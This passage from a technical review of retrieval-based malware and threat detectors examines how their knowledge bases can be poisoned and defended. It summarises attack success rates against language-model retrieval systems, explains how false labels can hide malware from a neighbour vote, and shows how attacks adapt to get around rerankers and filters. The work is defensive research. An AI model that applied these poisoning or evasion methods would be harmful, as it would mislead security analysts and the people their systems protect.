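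Batches are one more reason to split test data by date instead of at random. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that the F1 of EA4MP, a detector for malicious Python packages, fell from 92.7% to 71.6% when it was trained on packages from 2021 and 2022 and tested on newer ones. EA4MP is a trained classifier with no knowledge base, but the same change in attacks would affect a knowledge base frozen in 2022. Given this 21-point fall, AsmRAG's small decline may not carry over to packages. Several of AsmRAG's families, such as Neshta and Sality, are file-infecting viruses, which are close to the best case for retrieval.

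### Threats newer than the model's training

Zhao and colleagues checked whether MalTotal, which judges code without a store, owed its results to old malware that the language model remembered from training. They compared its results on packages from before May 2024 with its results on 260 malicious packages from after January 2025, which neither of the two tested models could have seen:

| Model | Language | F1, older packages | F1, newer packages |
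| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Python | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | JavaScript | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | Python | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | JavaScript | 93.1% | 89.2% |

All four scores fell, by 0.2 to 4.7 points. The newer set has only 130 malicious packages per language, so a difference of four or five points in recall could be chance, and the two sets also come from different collections. The result is encouraging for models that have to judge without a match in the knowledge base. But a package from 2025 may use a technique from 2022, so although the packages were new to the models, their techniques may not have been.

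*Trident* (2026), which describes a malware detector built on Gemini 3 Pro, sets out a better way to collect test data. The researchers gathered Windows malware that first appeared in 2026, a year after the model's training data end, and sampled in rotation from 520 families so that a few common ones would not dominate. Matching the programs to the conditions of the main experiment cut the set from nearly 5,000 to 589. This method would suit AsmRAG well, because its store covers only 17 families and so must lack most of the 520.

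Adding new facts to the store helps only if the search finds them. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave Llama 3 8B 466 true-or-false questions about software vulnerabilities from 2024:

| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.2% |
| Results of a similarity search | 57.6% |
| Results of similarity and keyword search combined | 62.5% |
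| The same, favouring documents with the same catalogue number | 72.7% |
| Hand-picked context | 82.8% |

Without evidence, the model answered "false" every time, so its 59.2% accuracy is just the share of false statements. Similarity search alone did not help. Of the changes to the search, matching the vulnerability's catalogue number exactly produced the largest gain. Malware has no such number, and attackers can easily change a file's hash. The model sometimes answered wrongly even when the search found the right document. One question was whether a flaw affected Firefox for iOS. The search found the correct entry, which named Focus, another Mozilla browser, but the model still got the question wrong.

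### Updating the store without retraining

An older system from Meta provides the clearest measurements of what new entries add. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, built a classifier that flags unsafe prompts for image generators. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model receives each prompt with the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones. They tested it on I2P++, a dataset that differs from the training data, and added examples to the library without retraining the model. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect), averaged over plain and disguised versions of the prompts:

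| Examples added to the original 7,050 | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples produced 60% of the total gain. Chen and colleagues chose them by grouping similar prompts and taking the central one from each group, so a small set covered a wide range. For a threat knowledge base, this suggests that a few entries for every threat family may help more than hundreds for the most common one.

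The gains are probably larger than they would be for real threats, because the added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts. In I2P++, the unsafe prompts come from one collection and the safe ones are photo captions from another, so a neighbour's style could reveal the label. The score with nothing added, 0.235, better indicates how the system handles something its library doesn't cover.

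Chen and colleagues also tested wrong entries by reversing every label in the library and removing the explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.5% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. With this model, wrong entries would mostly cause false alarms. AsmRAG's vote has no such bias, so a malicious function labeled "benign" would make it more likely to miss related malicious functions.

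### Responses to a missing match

Referring every unmatched item to an analyst is the most cautious response, but most unmatched items are harmless. If a team scans 10,000 files a day and 5% match nothing, reviewing those 500 files at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours of work a day. Referral is more practical after a series of filters. Karbab intends MAGMA for the roughly 0.1% of daily traffic that simpler tools can't settle, which would be ten files in this example.

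Falling back on the language model's own judgement is much cheaper. Zhao and colleagues ran MalTotal on 120,000 GitHub repositories, containing 7.3 million files, for $338. It flagged 1,553 repositories, and two security researchers reviewed each one. They found 502 false alarms, 487 repositories that openly described themselves as security tools or malware research, and 564 malicious repositories that nobody had reported before. Computing cost about 60 cents per discovery, so the manual review almost certainly cost more. A typical sample would yield fewer discoveries, because these repositories came from a list of ones with suspicious patterns of popularity. Nobody reviewed the other 118,000 or so, so the number of misses is unknown.

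The fallback works less well on compiled programs, at least with older models like the one in MAGMA's test without retrieval. A fallback verdict should also carry a note that no stored example supports it, since analysts would otherwise assume that it rests on a match. (Systems with a store make discoveries too. PyGuard found 219 malicious packages that PyPI's staff then confirmed, although a package can be new and still use a known pattern.)

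Searching live sources, such as threat feeds, can provide information on threats that appeared after the knowledge base was last updated. These searches take extra time, and uploading a confidential file to an outside service can expose its contents. Live sources help least with the newest threats, which nobody has reported yet. The results of Borah and colleagues suggest that such searches work best with an exact identifier, such as a domain name. Text from the open web is also unverified, so it lacks the main advantage of a curated knowledge base.

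AsmRAG's answer is to add confirmed cases to the knowledge base, but this would do little for new families, because the analyst sees only the programs that AsmRAG flags. If AsmRAG classifies a new family as benign, someone has to discover it another way, for example by investigating a break-in.

AsmRAG also adds only one function, the anchor, for each confirmed program. Even if that entry led AsmRAG to flag the same function in the next variant, one flagged function out of 100 is far below the 15% needed for a malicious verdict. Adding all of the program's functions would raise the share faster but would label a lot of harmless code as malicious. An analyst could pick out the malicious functions by hand, which is more accurate but takes much longer. Every new entry also gives attackers an opportunity to poison the knowledge base.

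## Experiments with a poisoned knowledge base

Poisoning means planting or altering entries in the knowledge base to make later verdicts wrong. Most experiments on it attack systems that answer factual questions. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants text that the search will retrieve and that will lead the model to give that answer. Against a threat classifier, an attacker may instead want malware to look benign, or harmless software to look malicious, which wastes analysts' time and can get a legitimate program blocked. If the system also recommends a response, the attacker may corrupt only that advice and leave the verdict unchanged.

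Someone who poisons a question-answering system has to guess how users will word their questions, but someone hiding malware controls the query, because the query is the malware. In a store of labelled code, a planted entry can pair genuine code with a false label, so the code contains no false statement for a reader or a filter to notice.

### Attacks on question answering

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) started this line of work. The attacker could add to a database of millions of texts but could not alter the language model. Planting five texts per target question made the system give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time, a rate called attack success. The defences tested did not stop the attack.

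Those conditions favour the attacker. The system also retrieved five texts per question, so the planted ones could fill the whole prompt. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones. The same paper presents CorruptRAG, an attack that needs one planted text per question. Its two versions succeeded 95% and 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

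Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested whether the design of the system changes the result. The attacker had write access, planted one text per question and did not know which design would read it. The database held 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and the 921 questions were ones for which the search normally found correct evidence among its top ten results. All four designs used the same model, GPT-5-mini:

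- A plain pipeline searches once and answers from ten passages.
- An agent can search again with new wording before it answers.
- A debate gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then argue.
- A recursive system writes code to sift through about 2,600 passages on the topic.

Korn tested the more fluent version of CorruptRAG and a plainly written wrong passage, which resembles an honest mistake in the database. Attack success is measured only on questions that the design answered correctly without an attack. The last column also excludes cases where the search missed the planted passage.

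| Design | Correct without attack | Success of CorruptRAG | Success of a plain wrong passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain pipeline | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive system | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The plain pipeline accepted an ordinary wrong passage about half the time, even with correct evidence beside it, which matters for any knowledge base with unintentional errors. The recursive system did best, but it also had far more genuine text to weigh against the planted passage, so Korn can't say how much of the gain comes from how it reads. A single bad passage among about 2,600 still misled it on a quarter of the questions.

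MAGMA resembles the plain pipeline more than the debate because its five runs all receive the same retrieved functions, so one planted function reaches every run. Giving each run a different malicious neighbour and a different harmless one would confine a single planted entry to one of the five answers. Four "malicious" answers would usually still produce a malicious verdict. However, each run would have less evidence, and Karbab has not tested this arrangement.

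Another possible protection is a reranker, a second model that reads each retrieved text together with the question and reorders the results. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted five texts per question and used a reranker trained only on ordinary text to choose the best five of 100 candidates. On Natural Questions, the reranker cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 72.6% to 34.8% and that of the fluent CorruptRAG attack from 85.0% to 27.2%.

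They then designed an attack with rerankers in mind, and success rose back to 72.2%. That attacker could inspect the reranker's parameters, but a version without this access still reached 63.0%. With a single planted text, the stronger version succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO, another question set. (The language model was Llama 3 8B, which answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions correctly with a reranker and no attack. A stronger model might resist better.)

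Against the PoisonedRAG attack, the reranker reduced the paper's F1 for finding planted texts from 0.91 to 0.24. The attacker plants five texts and the system keeps five, so this F1 equals the share of the final five that are planted. The number of planted texts among those five therefore fell from about 4.6 to 1.2. The adapted attack raised it back to about 4.2.

A reranker would do little to protect a malware knowledge base against poisoning. It scores how relevant a text is to the query, and a function that closely matches the suspicious one is relevant whatever its label.

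### Poisoned advice in an intrusion-detection assistant

Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, attacked a tool that protects internet-connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A conventional classifier names the type of attack, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking then explains it and recommends countermeasures, using a knowledge base of attack and device descriptions. The attacker, who could overwrite entries, replaced the descriptions of 18 types of attack with slightly reworded ones. The classifier never uses the knowledge base, so the poisoning could not change its classifications.

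The explanations and advice got somewhat worse. Eight language models scored the responses out of ten, and so did the researchers:

| Test data | Model judges, before | After | Researchers, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-IIoTset | 9.85 | 9.23 | 9.73 | 8.69 |
| CICIoT2023 | 9.69 | 8.62 | 9.67 | 8.43 |

In one example, an attacker was scanning a device for open ports (numbered entry points for network traffic). After five words in the stored description were changed, the model wrote about exposed interfaces and tied the traffic less clearly to port scanning. It also left out a tool made for detecting port scans, though its other recommendations, such as firewall rules, were still sensible.

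The drop is small, and some of it may come from the scoring. The judges' prompt always placed the original response first, and the researchers knew which response was which. But the poisoning was mild. The new descriptions kept most of the original meaning, and the prompt still named the attack correctly, so the model could draw on what it had learned about port scanning in training. Someone with the same access could have stored plainly harmful advice. Ikbarieh and colleagues did not test that or any defence.

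### How many false neighbours a vote tolerates

None of these experiments attacks a vote among neighbours, but AsmRAG's tolerance follows from its rule. A function gets a flag only if malicious neighbours supply more than 0.70 of the total similarity. Suppose that all neighbours are about equally similar and that, before the attack, they all have the correct label. The attacker then needs this many false labels among them:

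| Neighbours (k) | False "benign" labels that stop a flag | False "malicious" labels that cause one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 20 | 6 | 15 |
| 50 | 15 | 36 |

Hiding a malicious function takes at most half as many false entries as framing a harmless one, because the high threshold that limits false alarms also makes evasion easier. When Chen and colleagues reversed their classifier's labels, it erred towards false alarms because of its language model's safety training, which a vote lacks.

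The similarity weights barely change the number of false labels needed to remove a flag. If the genuine neighbours score 0.85 and the false ones are perfect matches at 1.00, five false labels out of twenty leave a malicious share of 12.75 / 17.75 = 0.72, which is still high enough for a flag. Six lower it to 0.66, which removes the flag. For a newer variant whose genuine neighbours average 0.75, five are enough. Fewer are needed when a function's neighbours already disagree. With 16 malicious neighbours out of 20, changing two labels lowers the share to 0.70 and removes the flag.

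A program's verdict depends on many functions, but an attacker could target nearly all of them at once. AsmRAG flagged about 89% of the functions in malicious test programs, so for a program with 100 functions, an attacker would have to prevent about 74 flags to get down to the file threshold of 0.15. Because the knowledge base takes in whole programs and every function inherits its program's label, six close relatives of the program, stored as benign, could supply six false neighbours for nearly every function. Counting at most one neighbour per source would force the attacker to get entries in through six separate sources.

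A larger k raises the number of false entries the vote can absorb, but the share it can absorb stays at 30%. This helps against a single bad label or an attacker who can plant only a few entries. It does little against an attacker who can plant entries in bulk, since planting fifteen may be no harder than planting six. Planted entries that closely match the query are retrieved at any k. Even without an attacker, entries from other families can outvote a rare family's few stored copies when k is large.

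Planted entries can also affect more than one target. A few points in an embedding space are close neighbours of many queries, and an attacker can create such points deliberately. In a Cisco blog post, Chang, Habler and Narajala cite research in which a single entry was the top result for over 84% of test queries. If code embeddings allow this too, six such entries labelled benign could use up all the wrong entries the vote can tolerate for most functions. The post gives no figures for code. It introduces a free Cisco scanner that flags entries returned for too many unrelated queries, but gives no detection rates. Some entries are naturally popular, and an attacker can avoid being flagged by dominating only one narrow topic, so the scanner can also check each category separately.

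### Ways into the store

Karbab's threat model for MAGMA excludes poisoning. It assumes that the attacker cannot reach the knowledge base, the model's parameters or the prompts, but can submit files repeatedly and see the verdict and confidence. That is reasonable for a private database with few editors. But the entries come from outside, so anyone who can influence a source can influence the knowledge base without breaking into it.

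AsmRAG could be led to a false "benign" label through the harmless half of its collection, part of which comes from sites such as SourceForge and GitHub, where anyone can publish software. Zhao and colleagues found 564 malicious repositories on GitHub that nobody had reported, so some malware could enter a store as harmless even if nobody meant to poison it. Clean Windows installations are a much safer source.

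Shared malware collections supply the other half, and if a file in one is mislabeled, so is every function in that file. The main risk is false alarms, which can occur when infected copies of a popular program outnumber the clean one. Attackers can plant new samples in a collection that keeps growing, but not in a fixed one such as SOREL-20M.

Text stores take in public threat feeds, vendors' reports and blogs. Ceraku notes in *RAG-H* that a standard pipeline treats everything it retrieves as equally authoritative, from MITRE ATT&CK to an unvetted blog post. A false report could change the advice for a whole type of attack, as the rewritten descriptions did in the intrusion-detection test. A store built from a user's mailbox, like that of Al Barwani and colleagues, is even easier for an attacker to reach, since anyone can send an email. An attacker could send innocuous messages for weeks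 so that a later phishing email resembles mail the store holds as legitimate.

AsmRAG's feedback loop adds a function after an analyst confirms a detection. The entry always gets a malware family's label, so the loop can't directly help an attacker hide malware. It could help to frame harmless software if the confirmed function also occurs in legitimate programs. The analyst's check offers limited protection, because it relies on the language model's own explanation. But the loop adds only one function per confirmed program, and framing a harmless function takes fifteen at k = 20. (An operator who also stored cleared alarms as benign would open the opposite route.)

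### Control of sources

The most direct defence is to keep bad entries out of the knowledge base, but researchers have studied it least. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies by the point in the pipeline that each attacks or protects. They counted 42 attacks that plant material in the knowledge base and only four defences that mainly protect its integrity. Most other defences try to catch planted material after the search returns it.

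Ceraku tested source control on threat intelligence with RAG-H, which gives each document a trust score when it arrives, based on signatures, format and the reputation of its source. At search time, RAG-H favours documents that other trusted documents support. The test store held 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, and the system retrieved five for each of 100 automatically generated questions. With a plain search, the median share of poisoned documents among the five was about 0.6, twice their share of the store. RAG-H reduced it to about 0.4.

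That means two poisoned documents out of five instead of three. In a vote with a threshold of 0.70, two false "benign" labels out of five would still prevent a flag. RAG-H also answered fewer questions correctly than the plain system on both the clean and the poisoned store. This was partly because it declined to answer or referred the question to an analyst when its evidence was weak. These responses counted as errors, so the accuracy score understates its caution. Its last safeguard may be more useful than the filtering. The system takes no automatic action if the trust score is low or the sources contradict each other, and an analyst must always approve blocking an address or isolating a computer.

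The approach assumes that a source's reputation predicts whether its next document is true. An attacker who takes over a trusted account, or behaves well for a year first, breaks that assumption. Ceraku did not test attackers who adapt.

### Filters that look for suspicious text

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that planted texts contain unusually many words related to the question and the attacker's intended answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved text. It then measures the density of words from the question and that answer in the text, and discards the text if the density is too high. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, uses a trained classifier that combines this density with other statistics.

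The attacker could write directly to the database and used the PoisonedRAG attack to plant five texts per question. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, attack success fell from 82.4% to 9.0% with FilterRAG and 6.0% with ML-FilterRAG. It was 5.0% with no planted texts, because the model sometimes gives the wrong answer even without an attack. The test was simpler than a real search, since each filter received exactly two planted and two clean texts.

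The filter needs a similarity threshold for deciding when two words count as related. This is separate from the threshold for retrieving entries. The researchers tried several values:

| Word threshold | FilterRAG, attack success | Accuracy | ML-FilterRAG, attack success | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 62.1% | 29.0% | 58.9% |
| 0.9 | 8.0% | 82.7% | 9.0% | 83.4% |
| 0.7 | 9.0% | 83.3% | 7.0% | 84.4% |
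| 0.6 (default) | 9.0% | 84.0% | 6.0% | 84.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 76.6% | 12.0% | 79.3% |
| 0.4 | 5.0% | 49.7% | 23.0% | 53.8% |

Accuracy is best at a threshold of 0.6 and falls on both sides, though with 100 questions the differences between 0.6 and 0.9 are too small to matter. At 1.0 only identical words count, so planted texts that use synonyms get past the filter. Below 0.6, loosely related words also count, and clean texts start to resemble planted ones. FilterRAG then discards so much that attack success keeps falling but accuracy drops sharply. ML-FilterRAG gets worse on both measures.

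FilterRAG is even more sensitive to its density cutoff, which is 0.2 by default. At 0.1, accuracy drops from 84.0% to 62.4%, and at 0.3, attack success rises from 9% to 20%. Edemacu and colleagues tested only the PoisonedRAG attack and included no texts written to avoid the filter. Xu and colleagues write that many filters rely on poison looking abnormal, while newer planted texts are fluent and fit in with the rest of the store. A genuine function with a false label doesn't look abnormal either, so this kind of filter would not detect it in AsmRAG's store.

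### Agreement among retrieved entries

Other defences compare the retrieved texts with one another and distrust the ones that disagree with the majority. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine this with two more checks:

- The first filter groups the texts with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group.
- The next one discards texts whose opening closely repeats the question.
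- An optional last check asks a language model whether a text contradicts what the model already believes.

The attacker could add documents to the store and planted five texts per question, and the search returned 50 texts. The first two filters cut attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The check for repeated wording accounted for nearly all of the gain on Natural Questions, cutting attack success to 4% by itself.

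An attacker who knew about the filters and reworded the planted texts got around that check, and success on Natural Questions rose to 32%. Turning on the last check halved it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The last check is also weakest where a threat store is most needed. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time, because it had no belief to compare with the text. (The first two filters caught all the planted texts in that small test.)

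A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited number of planted entries can't change the outcome, however the attacker writes them. RobustRAG, an earlier certified defence, has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. Its test results vary widely. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the adapted attack succeeded 69.2% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 72.2% without a defence. In Bin Munir and colleagues' test on 30 questions from Natural Questions, RobustRAG with a well-chosen setting held the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate to 6.7%.

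The proportion of planted texts probably explains most of the difference. About four of the five retrieved texts were planted in the first test, and at most five of fifty in the second. A method that relies on most texts being genuine should fail in the first test. TrustRAG, which groups the texts and uses the model's own knowledge, did better in that test but still let the attack through 48.0% of the time. One hundred questions took 25 minutes with RobustRAG and 17 with TrustRAG, compared with about three with neither defence.

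*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate encoder to read the question with each retrieved text and measures how the text changes the encoder's internal state. It treats texts that push the state in an unusual direction as suspect and keeps at most half of the set. The paper proves that no planted text survives if fewer than half are planted, the honest texts push in similar directions, and every planted text pushes in a different direction. An operator can't check the last condition without knowing which texts are planted, and so can't confirm that the guarantee applies.

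When an attacker with write access planted one text among ten, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 32% to 61% of the time against plain systems and 3% to 11% against RAGSentinel. With two planted texts, success against RAGSentinel stayed below 14%. From about four, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one, which is close to where the proof stops applying. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole method but could not query the encoder, and the largest effect they highlight is a rise in attack success from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. With no attack, the defence lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MS-MARCO from 86% to 72%, while Mistral 7B's accuracy did not fall.

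Comparing entries works better when more are retrieved. With one planted text, attack success against RAGSentinel on HotpotQA fell from 8% with eight retrieved texts to 2% with eighteen. TRIS failed almost completely with five retrieved texts, with attack success of 85% to 93%, but became stable with ten or more.

Agreement among neighbours is harder to interpret in a threat store, because unpoisoned neighbours often have different labels. A single neighbour labelled malicious among benign ones may be the only stored copy of a rare routine, and a filter that removes outliers would delete it.

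AsmRAG's vote itself tests for agreement, but when an attacker is trying to hide malware, it tolerates only 30% false labels rather than nearly half. Lowering the vote threshold to 0.55 would raise the number of false "benign" labels an attacker needs from six to nine out of twenty. On Karbab's validation data, the same change raised the share of harmless functions flagged from 0.8% to 2.3%.

The system could also certify each flag by calculating how many planted entries, each a perfect match with a false label, would overturn it. This is possible because each planted entry can displace at most one genuine neighbour. If all twenty neighbours have a similarity of 0.85, overturning the flag takes six planted entries when all the neighbours are malicious and two when sixteen are. The calculation makes no assumption about what planted entries look like, so attackers can't defeat it by disguising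 them. It does assume that the existing labels are right, and it doesn't estimate how many entries an attacker could plant.
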